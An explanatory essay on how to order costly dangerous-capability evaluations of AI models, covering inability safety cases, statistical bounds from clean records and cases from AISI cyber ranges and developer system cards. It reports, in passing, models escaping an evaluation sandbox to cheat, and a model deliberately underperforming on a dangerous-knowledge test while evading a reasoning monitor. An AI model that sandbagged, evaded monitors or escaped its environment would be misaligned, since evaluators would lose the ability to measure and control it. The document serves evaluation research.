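# Which tests to run first when checking that an AI model lacks a dangerous capability, given that tests differ in cost

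## The claim that a model lacks a capability, and what checking it costs

Dangerous-capability evaluations test AI models for abilities that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into a company's network unaided or helping a novice make a pathogen. Developers run these tests before they release a model, and so do outside bodies such as the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). Very often they need a negative result, because if the model lacks the dangerous capability, the developer can argue that releasing it adds little risk, however good or bad its safeguards are.

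AISI's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* gives this reasoning a fixed structure. Evaluators list the ways someone could use the model to do harm, specifying the attacker, the means and the target. They focus on the easiest of these, choose test tasks to represent them, and show that the model fails the tasks even after a proper effort to get its best performance. This effort, called elicitation, includes prompting, supplying tools, and fine-tuning (further training on the task). AISI considers the argument good for models well below dangerous levels of capability, but increasingly doubtful for models near them.

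The tests differ greatly in cost. Putting a question to a model costs cents, one attempt at a simulated network attack can cost hundreds of dollars, and a laboratory trial with human participants requires people, bench time and materials. AISI's *Optimal stopping* (2026) adds that evaluations are becoming longer and more expensive, while faster release cycles leave less time to run them. Evaluators therefore have to choose which tests to run first, and the order determines both the total cost and how strong a claim they can make at the end. To compare orders, they need to know what it means to claim that a model lacks a capability, and how much a failed attempt by the model supports that claim.

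### Three meanings of "lacks"

"The model lacks the capability" can mean that no one could get the model to succeed with any prompt, tool, budget or fine-tuning. It can also mean that the model succeeds at less than a stated rate on a stated set of tasks. Or it can mean that the model will not do the task when people use it, which is a claim about propensity (what a model tends to do) rather than what it can do.

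One reproducible success refutes the claim that no elicitation method would work, but no number of failures can prove it, because the claim covers methods nobody has tried. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) goes further and argues that a clean result is almost no evidence for the claim, because even a capable model would produce the harmful output so rarely that a clean result is nearly as likely whether or not the model has the capability. That seems right for a fixed list of prompts but too strong for a skilled and persistent attempt. By Kaur's own formulas, a failed attempt is meaningful evidence when the method would usually have elicited the capability from a model that had it, though it leaves open whether a better method exists.

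Tests can directly address the claim about a rate, but they can support at most an upper limit. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (Chang, 2026), a work of general statistics, shows that a finite run of failures can justify saying that a probability is below some small number, but never that it is zero. The test conditions are also part of the claim. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks with token budgets far above the usual ones (tokens are the short pieces of text by which developers meter and bill a model's work). Performance rose substantially on several benchmarks, including cybersecurity. A failure on a small budget may mean only that the budget ran out, so "succeeds less than 5% of the time" is incomplete unless it also specifies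 the number of tokens and the tools available.

Propensity needs different tests from capability. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, explains that a model can have either without the other, since it may obediently help a malicious user or break rules while trying to be helpful. The two can also occur together. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their isolated environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face, another AI company, obtaining information that helped them cheat on the evaluation. Capability tests remove willingness as a factor as far as possible. AISI explicitly directs models to attack and, in its most recent range tests, used models with their cyber safeguards disabled. A success therefore does not show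 that the model would attack anyone unasked. A model that cannot attack will not do so in use, but good behaviour in use is no evidence of inability. Willingness can still distort the result if a model deliberately underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging.

### What makes up a check

A check is a type of test combined with a method for eliciting the capability and a method for grading. A trial is one independent run of a check. A success is a trial in which the model shows the capability, which is bad news for the developer. A clean record is a series of trials with no successes.

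Trials are independent only if nothing carries over from one to the next. An expert who sends a model a hundred prompts, adapting each to the last reply, has therefore run one trial, as Kaur insists. A second trial requires starting again with a different operator or random seed. McFadyen and colleagues let a model submit up to 999 answers within one run, which also counts as one trial. Counting each prompt or submission as a trial overstates how many independent trials the model has failed.

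Each trial has a generation cost, g, and a grading cost, r, for a total of c = g + r. The generation cost covers the test design, computing, laboratory time and participants needed to obtain one attempt from the model. The grading cost covers deciding whether the attempt succeeded. Test design is hard to count because its cost is incurred once and spread over every later trial. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network for testing hacking ability, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The published price of a run covers the tokens but not those months of work.

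How informative a trial is depends on two rates. Sensitivity, q1, is the chance that one trial shows a success if the model has the capability. The false-positive rate, q0, is the chance that one trial shows a success if the model lacks it. False positives occur even with automatic scoring. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes an experiment by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, in which six models tried to speed up the training of a small language model. Two of them, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, appeared to make gains, but careful verification showed that these were random noise. Cheating of the kind OpenAI disclosed would also produce false positives, because a scorer that checks only the final answer would credit the model with solving a task it had bypassed.

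### Four patterns of cost

Generation and grading can each be cheap or expensive, which gives four combinations. Published prices are easiest to find for long runs by AI agents (models that act over many steps with tools), where generation is expensive and software grades the results at almost no cost.

The best-documented check of this sort is The Last Ones, an AISI cyber range (a simulated network for attack exercises). It has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full takeover of a corporate network, and AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to complete them. Software registers each step. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports results for runs of up to 100 million tokens. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, was the first model to finish, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts and averaging 22 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, which averaged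 16 steps, and GPT-5.4 each had ten runs and never finished. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10 attempts and a newer checkpoint, or saved version, of Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. The newer checkpoint also solved a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, where the earlier one had failed. A negative result therefore applies only to the version tested, and a later version with the same name may succeed.

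We found no dollar figure for a run of The Last Ones, but there are figures for Zero Energy, the harder range that AISI built later. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run and that the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 12 of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra, which lost a twelfth run to an infrastructure fault. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median run of GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, while that of GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The fastest run cost about $50.

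The published medians are for successful runs. A model stops once it solves the range, but a model that fails will usually continue until it has used up its token budget. The failed runs that serve as evidence that a model lacks the capability may therefore well cost more than those medians. For example, $168 for 73.1 million tokens is about $2.30 per million. At that rate, a failed run of The Last Ones that used all 100 million of its tokens would cost about $230, though prices differ between models.

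Longer tasks cost far more. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate* reports AISI's finding that an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a human one minute, millions on a one-hour task, and billions on a one-week task. At the same rate, one attempt that uses a billion tokens costs $2,300. METR allowed up to $10,000 per run in its training experiment, including computing.

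Multiple-choice questions are cheap to run and grade, since a script can compare the model's letter with an answer key. SafetyBench, one of the suites that Kaur examines, uses this format and includes a subset of 2,100 questions about safety. A recent question set closer to dangerous capabilities is DualChem, the subject of FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. The company Scale AI developed it with a US government centre for AI standards. It has 600 questions about chemistry with both harmless and harmful uses, which experts curated and PhD-level evaluators reviewed. DualChem is similarly cheap to grade if an answer key can replace a chemist. Neither set appears to have a published running cost. If each question takes 1,000 tokens, and tokens cost ten times the rate worked out above, all 600 DualChem questions would cost about $14, or a little over two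 cents each. The main expense is writing the questions, which Scale has already spread over roughly 30 models.

For open-ended laboratory protocols, most of the cost is in grading. A model can write a procedure in minutes, but a specialist then has to judge whether it would work. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts using a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. Those protocols cost more to generate than a model's would because people wrote them, but the grader has to judge the same thing in both cases. No published cost for this grading has turned up either. If two specialists each spend an hour on a protocol at $150 an hour, the rate METR assumed for skilled labour in its experiment, grading costs $300 per protocol, while generating 10,000 tokens of text costs about 23 cents even at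 the higher rate assumed for the questions. This difference explains the appeal of a weak grader (cheap and error-prone, often a model) over a strong one (expensive and trusted, often a specialist).

Trials with human participants are expensive both to run and to grade. One example is the 153-person laboratory trial that CSIS mentions, which found no significant effect of mid-2025 models on whether participants completed a multistage procedure. Such a trial needs people and laboratory time, and then someone must establish what each participant achieved. A search found no figure for what this trial cost.

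### What a clean record rules out

Suppose that each trial succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that all n trials fail is then (1 − p)^n. A high p makes a clean record unlikely, so a clean record counts against high values of p. By convention the cut-off is the value at which a record this clean would occur one time in twenty:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, and so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

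If a model has no successes in n trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on its success rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For ten trials, 0.05^(1/10) is 0.741, so the bound is 25.9%. Ten failures in a row are therefore compatible with a model that succeeds about one time in four. The number of trials needed for a chosen bound p is n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). For p = 1%, this gives 298.07, so the bound requires 299 trials without a success.

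The formula is the zero-success case of the exact interval that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934 for any number of successes. For mental arithmetic, the bound is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3 and, for small p, the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The table also shows what each record would cost on The Last Ones, assuming $230 for every failed run.

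| Failed trials, no success | Exact 95% bound | Rule of three | Token cost at $230 a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45.1% | 60% | $1,150 |
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% | $2,300 |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% | $6,900 |
| 59 | 4.95% | 5.1% | $13,600 |
| 299 | 0.997% | 1.003% | $68,800 |

Ruling out a success rate above 1%, rather than above 26%, takes thirty times as many trials and thirty times the money. Ruling out a rate above one in ten thousand takes about 30,000 trials. On a question set, the 299 trials needed for the 1% bound would cost a few dollars.

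Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each failed The Last Ones in all ten of AISI's attempts, so the bound leaves success rates of up to 26% open for both. Mythos Preview's first checkpoint succeeded in three of ten attempts. Fisher's exact test, a standard way of comparing two small sets of counts, gives a one-sided probability of about 0.105 for a split at least this lopsided if Mythos Preview and either of the other models were equally able. Completions alone therefore don't clearly distinguish Mythos Preview from the models that never finished the range. The average number of steps completed, 16 for Opus 4.6 and 22 for Mythos Preview, adds information that the pass-or-fail count leaves out.

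The bound also assumes that every trial had a fair chance of succeeding. Three older models, Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 Codex, had 15 runs each on The Last Ones up to 10 million tokens, but only five each up to 100 million. According to The Decoder, no tested model solved the range with fewer than 30 million tokens, so ten of each model's fifteen runs stopped before the point at which any model is known to have finished. The five long runs support a bound of only 45%, rather than the 18% obtained by counting all fifteen.

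Dependence between trials also weakens the record. Question writers often produce many items from a few templates, and a model that fails one item will tend to fail others from the same template. Kaur applies a standard correction, dividing the number of items by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of a family of similar items and ρ is the correlation within it. With families of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 600 questions would count as about 176 independent ones. A clean record on them would put the upper bound on the rate near 1.7% instead of 0.5%. Kaur treats the correction as a first approximation, but dependence of this kind always makes the true bound looser.

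### What one failure is worth

The zero-success bound limits how often the model succeeds on a particular check. An evaluator usually wants to know something further, namely whether the model has the capability at all, and for that the sensitivity of the check matters. A failed trial has probability 1 − q1 if the model has the capability and 1 − q0 if it lacks it. The ratio of the two is the factor by which the failure should shift the odds towards absence. Kaur takes the logarithm to base 2, so that evidence comes in bits and the bits from independent trials add up:

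evidence per trial = log2[(1 − q0)/(1 − q1)].

One bit of evidence doubles the odds that the capability is absent. In a check with q1 = 0.9 and q0 = 0.1, a failure is nine times as likely from a model without the capability (0.9) as from a model with it (0.1), so it provides log2 9, or 3.17, bits. An evaluator who began at even odds would put the chance that the model has the capability at one in ten after one failure and about one in 82 after two. Kaur compares this with a passive prompt list on which a risky model produces harm once in 1,000 prompts and an acceptable one once in 2,000. It would take about 4,400 such prompts to match the evidence from the single trial. The rates are illustrative and were not measured on any actual procedure.

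High sensitivity is of little use if the false-positive rate is also high. If q1 and q0 are both 0.9, dangerous and harmless models are equally likely to produce a failed trial, so a failure provides no evidence. With q1 = 0.9 and q0 = 0.85, five failed trials yield 2.92 bits, less than one failed trial of the check with q0 = 0.1. A high rate of successful attacks on known-dangerous models is therefore weak support for a check unless its designers also report how often it "succeeds" against harmless ones.

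Measuring q1 requires a positive control, a model known to have the capability. Kaur observes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their checks detect the capability in them. The AISI results allow a rough estimate if the capability is defined as being as good at network attack as the first Mythos Preview checkpoint, which makes that checkpoint the control. Its three successes in ten runs suggest q1 = 0.3, and q0 can be set to zero, since a model is unlikely to take over the network by accident. One failed run of The Last Ones then provides 0.51 bits of evidence for absence, and GPT-5.4's ten failures provide 5.1 bits, which multiplies the odds of absence by about 35. But AISI also ran the control only ten times, so the exact 95% interval for q1 runs from 7% to 65%. Over that range, the ten failures provide between 1 and 15 bits.

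If the newer checkpoint serves as the control, q1 rises to 0.6 and the same ten failures come to 13.2 bits. GPT-5.4 has not changed, but the claim is now that it lacks a greater capability, which is easier to show. Zero Energy looks even more sensitive. Twelve successes in twelve runs put its sensitivity for a model like GPT-6.2 Astra at 78% or more with 95% confidence, using the same calculation as for a clean record but with success and failure swapped. One failed run would then carry at least 2.2 bits. That figure applies to the range as AISI ran it, with a misconfigured router that gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended. Fixing the router would make the range harder, so its sensitivity would need to be measured again.

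All these figures assume that the model under test responds to the check as the control did. A model that recognises an evaluation and holds back would fail more often than its ability explains, so each failure would be weaker evidence that it lacks the capability than the formula implies.

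## The case for running cheap checks first

Ten failed runs of The Last Ones range cost about $2,300, and a much cheaper test can sometimes make them unnecessary. To take over a corporate network unaided, a model must be able to find and exploit flaws in individual programs. If it cannot do that on a small practice target, it cannot take over the network either.

The same reasoning applies to any dangerous task that requires an easier skill, since a model without the skill cannot do the task. An evaluator who relies on this reasoning has to defend only the claims that the task requires the skill and that a model failing the cheap test lacks the skill.

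Running a cheap test first can save a lot of money. Let s be the cost of the cheap test, e the cost of the expensive one, and f the share of models that fail the cheap test. Running the cheap test first costs s + (1 − f)e on average, compared with e for the expensive test alone, so it saves money when f is greater than s/e. At the token prices assumed earlier, 600 multiple-choice questions cost about $14. Asking them before ten runs of the range saves money even if only one model in 160 fails them.

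A drawback of screening with a cheap test is that some capable models may never reach the expensive one. Suppose a model with the capability fails the cheap test with probability m, because it refuses to answer, misreads the format or runs out of tokens. The two tests together then catch at most a fraction 1 − m of capable models, however good the expensive test is. Evaluators can reduce m by lowering the pass mark. More models without the capability will then pass, but this only adds the cost of running the expensive test, which can still clear them.

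Whether the model needs the skill depends on what its user can already do. CSIS describes the expertise and resources needed for an attack as rungs on a ladder, and points out that a state, a criminal group or an expert already has some of them. Skilled hackers may need a model only for the tedious work of moving through a network, so its failure to find the initial flaw would not show that it can't help them. Such a failure is much stronger evidence that the model can't carry out an attack unaided, because it would then have to do every step itself.

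### How developers and institutes stage their tests

AISI's inability template relies on this kind of argument when it focuses on the easiest ways to do harm. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) works the argument out in full for cyberattacks. In one example, a model helps a technical non-expert find and exploit vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure. The paper counts this as a risk if the model raises the non-expert to the next tier of attacker, a "cybersecurity apprentice". Since nobody can test that on real infrastructure, the paper substitutes capture-the-flag tasks, in which the solver breaks into a system to find a hidden string. Experts or baseline experiments then have to show that these tasks are a good guide to real ability.

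For each risk, the evaluators define one or more ways of running the tasks: fully automated, automated with human oversight, or as an experiment on how much the model helps people. Goemans and colleagues measure performance in every setup they define and require the results together to show inability, so even if the model fails the automated tasks, the evaluators must still run any human experiment they defined. The template saves money by leaving out risks that are harder for an attacker to carry out, but the easier ones can still be expensive to test. For example, helping a novice may be the easiest route to harm, yet measuring it properly may take human participants. The proxy tasks also don't cover new kinds of attack, for which Goemans and colleagues rely on monitoring after release and a commitment to revise the safety case.

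OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) separates cheap tests from expensive ones. Every covered model goes through "scalable evaluations", which are automated tests with an "indicative threshold" that OpenAI sets in advance. The more expensive "deep dives" include red-teaming by experts, laboratory studies and assessments by outside evaluators. OpenAI's reason for using automated tests is that it can now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run.

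The results of the automated tests go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI's leaders. If a model stays below the thresholds, the group may conclude that the model lacks the capability and recommend no further action. If the model crosses them, the group can recommend safeguards without a deep dive. Deep dives are for cases where the group needs more evidence to make a recommendation, though it can also choose to order one when a model may be nearing the highest level of danger. OpenAI also plans periodic deep dives to validate the automated tests, because it could not estimate m without them.

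OpenAI's framework has two levels of danger, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model is High if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up attacks, for example by automating them from end to end against reasonably hardened targets. It is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. In April 2025, OpenAI judged that its o3 and o4-mini models did not reach High in any of the three areas it tracked. Within months, that judgment became harder to make for new models. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance*, scores on capture-the-flag challenges rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. The company began to plan and evaluate as though each new model could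 be High. Once models pass a cheap test, its results can no longer show that they lack the dangerous capability.

Google DeepMind sets an "alert threshold" for its early-warning evaluations, meant to flag a model that might reach a dangerous level of capability before the next round of testing. A model that reaches the threshold gets a closer assessment, with outside experts if necessary.

Anthropic has used an even cheaper check, comparing a new model with one it has already assessed. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concludes from a set of evaluations that the model does not advance the capability frontier beyond Mythos Preview, and so leaves the company's low estimate of the risk unchanged. According to *Section 2*, an unofficial summary of the Mythos Preview evaluations, the version of Anthropic's policy adopted in February 2026 puts less weight on yes-or-no thresholds and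 requires the company to discuss how a "significantly more capable" model affects the previous risk report.

This kind of comparison is safe only if the new model is no better at any skill that matters. A model can be weaker overall and still be better at, say, designing proteins. A lack of overall improvement is therefore a reason to test less, but not to skip tests of the skills the danger depends on.

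### Claude Opus 5.5 and the CB-2 threshold

Anthropic distinguishes CB-1, which concerns help with known chemical or biological weapons, from CB-2, which concerns novel ones. Its biology checks vary widely in cost. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 covers automated tasks, expert red-teaming, and uplift trials, which compare people working with and without the model.

In September 2026 Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5.5 had not reached CB-2. It had concluded the same about several earlier models, though with decreasing confidence. In June, when it released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (one model with different levels of safeguards), it called the judgement much less clear than before. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 placed the model at CB-1 but not CB-2, and described it as no more capable overall than Fable 5. To the extent that a finding relies on such a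 comparison, the uncertainty about the earlier model applies to it too.

For Mythos 5.1, the last of these cases before Opus 5.5 and released three weeks earlier, Anthropic relied mainly on red-teaming by experts and non-experts rather than on cheap checks. In that red-teaming, the model fell short on strategic judgement, expert-level ideas and well-calibrated technical advice. This reliance on red-teaming is expected near a threshold. Mythos Preview had already saturated many of the concrete tests, scoring too high for them to distinguish it from a more dangerous model. Once models saturate the cheap checks, running them first stops saving money, because every new model goes on to the expensive tests.

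When a model fails an expensive check, the reason for the failure also matters. In *Claude Opus 5*, a commentary on the July card, thezvi attributes the model's relative weakness in offensive cybersecurity and biological threats partly to Anthropic's avoidance of relevant training. If that is correct, someone able to fine-tune the model might restore some of the missing capability. The failures would support a claim about the model as released, but they would be weaker evidence about what it could do after further training.

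### GPT-6 Astra

In OpenAI's tiered testing of GPT-6 Astra, automated tests were enough to rule out the Critical level in biology but not in cybersecurity, where more expensive work followed.

To test whether GPT-6 Astra reaches the High level in biology, OpenAI ran four question sets about troubleshooting laboratory work and compared the scores with thresholds based on human experts' performance. The model refuses some of these questions, so the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also gives a score that counts every refusal as a correct answer.

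| Test | Questions | Threshold | Score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multimodal virology troubleshooting | 322 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 108 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 60 | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 156 | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

On the tacit-knowledge set, the adjustment changes the result. Astra's raw score is well below the threshold, but its two scores differ by 16 of the 60 questions, and counting those 16 as correct puts it above the threshold. Without the adjustment, a model could have appeared to lack the knowledge because it was well behaved. The adjustment reduces m cheaply, though it sends some harmless models on for further scrutiny.

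Astra missed the threshold on ProtocolQA even after the adjustment. If OpenAI regarded each skill as strictly necessary, that failure alone would have cleared the model. OpenAI treated Astra as High because three of the four results were above their thresholds, though it allowed that laboratory studies might later change the verdict. OpenAI therefore uses these tests as indicators of a general ability, and a model has to do badly on more than one to be cleared. That seems wise, since the 80th percentile of experts is a demanding threshold for a skill that a model helping a novice merely needs to have.

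The Critical level covers a model that helps an expert develop a highly dangerous novel agent, or that completes the whole engineering process without human intervention. For this level, OpenAI tested whether Astra could predict how biological sequences behave. In one test, the model received 5,000 labelled variants of the protein shell of a virus used in gene therapy and had to predict how well 1,100 others would package genetic material. OpenAI's provisional threshold was a rank correlation of 0.600 between prediction and measurement; a simple baseline scores 0.288. For such tests, OpenAI used a version of Astra trained to be helpful without refusing. None of the four results crossed its threshold, and OpenAI concluded that it did not need to treat Astra as Critical in biology.

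This conclusion depends on OpenAI's hypothesis that novel design is a bottleneck. Three of the four tests were new, and the company expects to change its methods and thresholds as it learns more. An expert may also already have specialised software for predicting protein behaviour, in which case a model that can't predict it could still help with the rest of the project.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capability in its model Astra, based on expert assessments and a few days of internal evaluations. OpenAI had not yet found that Astra was Critical, but it paused internal work on the model that did not meet stricter security requirements and extended monitoring to all the model's uses as an agent. Failing to clear a model can thus disrupt work and require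 more computing even before any further testing. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the computing needed for its new monitoring at roughly 20% of that used to run the models it monitors.

The further testing took until 1 September. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, an automated test of writing exploits for known vulnerabilities. The company was concerned about contamination, meaning that the model might have seen the material in training, which would raise the false-positive rate. It therefore built a second set from 20 serious vulnerabilities in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, that had become public more recently. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two previously unknown vulnerabilities.

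Experts then led tests against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In the browser, Astra built an attack that escaped the browser's isolation and ran commands on the host computer when someone opened a web page. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to go from an ordinary user account to full control. These results closely match the definition of Critical, and OpenAI designated Astra its first model at that level. The cheap tests had correctly identified a model that needed closer examination.

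OpenAI's framework may change. In August the company said it would revise the document, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the rewriting was already under way. The September card for Astra still used the High and Critical levels.

The card also gives a reason not to clear a model on multiple-choice questions alone. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on WMDP, a question set about dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When researchers also told Astra to evade detection, a monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions it had deliberately got wrong. The same monitor caught nearly all such questions for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was following instructions, so the experiment does not show that it would underperform unprompted. But OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch covert underperformance.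 Under a cheap-first procedure, a model that held back on the cheap test would never be given the expensive one.

### Which check goes first when one success ends the testing

Skill tests like these save money when the model fails. Ordering can also save money when success on any one check would demonstrate the dangerous capability itself, because the evaluator can stop at the first success. The best order is the one that reaches a success at the lowest expected cost.

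Suppose that the model has the capability and that, given this, the checks succeed or fail independently of one another. Take two checks, A and B, that stand next to each other in the plan, with costs cA and cB and sensitivities qA and qB. The evaluator reaches them only if all earlier checks have failed. From there, the expected cost of the pair is:

A first: cA + (1 − qA)cB

B first: cB + (1 − qB)cA

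In the first line, the evaluator always pays for A and pays for B only if A fails. Subtracting the second line from the first leaves qB·cA − qA·cB. Running A first is therefore cheaper when qA·cB is greater than qB·cA, which is the same as

qA/cA > qB/cB.

Swapping A and B does not affect the rest of the plan. Earlier checks have already happened, and the evaluator reaches later ones only if both A and B fail, which has probability (1 − qA)(1 − qB) in either order. Any plan that is not in descending order of q1/c has two adjacent checks in the wrong order, and swapping them lowers the expected cost. Repeating this produces a plan in descending order, so no other order can be cheaper.

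The rule often puts cheap checks first, but not always. Suppose one check costs $10 and has a sensitivity of 0.001, while another costs $230 and has a sensitivity of 0.3. The expensive check has the higher ratio of sensitivity to cost, and running it first costs $237.00 on average instead of $239.77. An evaluator who doesn't know the sensitivities still has a good reason to start with the cheap check. Wrongly running check A before check B adds at most qB·cA to the expected cost, where qB is B's sensitivity and cA is A's price. Because qB is at most 1, the added cost can't exceed A's price. Starting with the $10 check can therefore add at most $10 to the expected cost, compared with up to $230 for starting with the expensive one.

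The savings are larger when the prices are further apart. Suppose, for illustration, that there are three tests of a model's ability to attack a hardened system. A short automated attempt costs $10 and has a sensitivity of 0.1, a long one costs $230 and has a sensitivity of 0.3, and an expert-led assessment costs $20,000 and has a sensitivity of 0.9. Assume also that none of them gives false positives. The ratio of sensitivity to cost falls as the price rises, so the rule orders the tests from cheapest to most expensive.

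| Expected cost | Cheapest first | Most expensive first |
|---|---|---|
| The model has the capability | $12,817 | $20,024 |
| The model lacks the capability | $20,240 | $20,240 |
| One chance in ten that it has the capability | $19,498 | $20,218 |

The better order saves 36% if the model has the capability, contrary to the developer's claim, but nothing if the model lacks it, because without false positives the evaluator then runs every check. With a one in ten chance that the model has the capability, the expected saving is under 4%. The q1/c rule is correct whatever the odds, because the cost of testing an incapable model is the same in any order.

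A false positive could also end testing early for a harmless model, but with the wrong verdict, so an evaluator should verify a success before stopping. The proof assumes that attempts succeed or fail independently. If the plan allows for fifty of the $10 attempts, the rule places all fifty before the first $230 attempt, because each has the same high ratio. If the attempts were independent, a capable model would fail all fifty only about one time in 200, so after such a run an evaluator might reasonably suspect that short attempts cannot elicit this capability and move on to the long one. Whether models that fail cheap checks also tend to fail costly ones is an empirical question that the proof does not resolve.

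For a model that lacks the capability, ordering can save money only if a failure is allowed to end the testing, as in the argument from a necessary skill. If the results are independent, swapping neighbouring tests as before shows that the best order runs tests with the highest chance of failure per dollar first. But each added test that can end the testing increases the chance of clearing a capable model by mistake. If three independent tests each wrongly fail one capable model in twenty, together they clear about one in seven. A developer unwilling to accept that risk has to run every check in the plan, and can save money only by choosing which checks to include, based on how much evidence each provides for its cost.

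## The case for running the checks that give most evidence per unit of cost

The bits of evidence from independent failed trials add up, so an evaluator who knows how many bits a claim requires can buy them wherever they cost least. On this view, the check to run first is the one with the highest ratio of evidence to cost,

log2[(1 − q0)/(1 − q1)] / (g + r),

whether a single trial costs cents or thousands of dollars. The idea comes from optimal experimental design, the branch of statistics concerned with choosing experiments that teach the most for a given outlay. An evaluator who follows it may skip some cheap checks altogether.

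The comparison has to include what each test costs. Kaur treats the failed red-team campaign that matched a passive list of about 4,400 prompts as very cheap evidence, which is true if we count trials rather than money. At a little over two cents each, the price assumed earlier for a multiple-choice question, 4,400 prompts cost about $100, while an expert who spends eight hours on the campaign at $150 an hour costs $1,200. The list is therefore cheaper, provided that its prompts are independent and software can grade the answers. If a specialist must spend even one minute on each answer, grading adds $11,000 at the same hourly rate, and the campaign is far cheaper.

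### How much evidence to buy

Kaur sets the required amount from the costs of the two possible errors. Let L be the cost of clearing a dangerous model divided by the cost of needlessly delaying a harmless one, and let P be the probability, after testing, that the model is dangerous. In units of one needless delay, release carries an expected loss of P × L and delay an expected loss of 1 − P. Release is the better choice when

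P/(1 − P) ≤ 1/L.

If the odds of danger before testing are O, clean results must divide them by L × O to bring them down to 1/L.

If a regulator considers a mistaken release 100 times as bad as a needless delay and starts at even odds that the model has the dangerous capability, clean results must divide those odds by 100, which takes 6.64 bits of evidence. On The Last Ones, with the sensitivity of 0.3 estimated earlier, this requires 13 failed runs, or about $3,000 at $230 each. GPT-5.4 failed ten, three fewer than required. For a passive prompt list, Kaur calculates that meeting the same standard takes 915 prompts if a dangerous model produces harm once in 100 prompts and an acceptable one half as often. The number rises to 92,097 if the dangerous model produces harm only once in 10,000 prompts.

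The number of bits grows only with the logarithm of L, so even large disagreements about L have a modest effect on how much testing is needed. A regulator who thinks a mistaken release is 1,000 times as bad as a delay, rather than 100 times, needs to see the model fail 20 runs of the range instead of 13.

The prior odds have the same mathematical role, but they are easier to abuse. A developer who starts out 99% sure that its model is harmless, and also sets L to 100, needs to divide the odds by only 1.01, so one failed run is more than enough. An outsider who starts at even odds would require 13 failed runs from the same developer. The formula doesn't determine whose prior is right, so a developer that wants its clean record to persuade others has to use prior odds that they accept.

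### Two checks compared

Suppose an evaluator has two checks, A and B, neither of which ever gives a false positive. A trial of A costs 1 unit and has a sensitivity of 0.05, while a trial of B costs 30 units and has a sensitivity of 0.9. The evaluator needs to divide the odds that the model has the dangerous capability by 100.

A model with the capability fails one trial of A with probability 0.95, so 90 failures are needed to bring 0.95^n to 0.01 or below. The same model fails one trial of B with probability 0.1, so two failures are enough, since 0.1² = 0.01.

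| | Check A | Check B |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of one trial | 1 | 30 |
| Sensitivity (q1) | 0.05 | 0.9 |
| Evidence from one failed trial | 0.074 bits | 3.32 bits |
| Evidence per unit of cost | 0.074 bits | 0.111 bits |
| Failed trials needed | 90 | 2 |
| Cost of certifying absence | 90 | 60 |
| Average cost to the first success, if the model is capable | 20 | 33 |

Although B costs thirty times as much per trial as A, it costs less overall to show with B that the model lacks the capability. But if the model has the capability, A exposes it at a lower average cost. A capable model needs an average of 20 trials to succeed on A, costing 20 units, and 1.11 trials to succeed on B, costing about 33.

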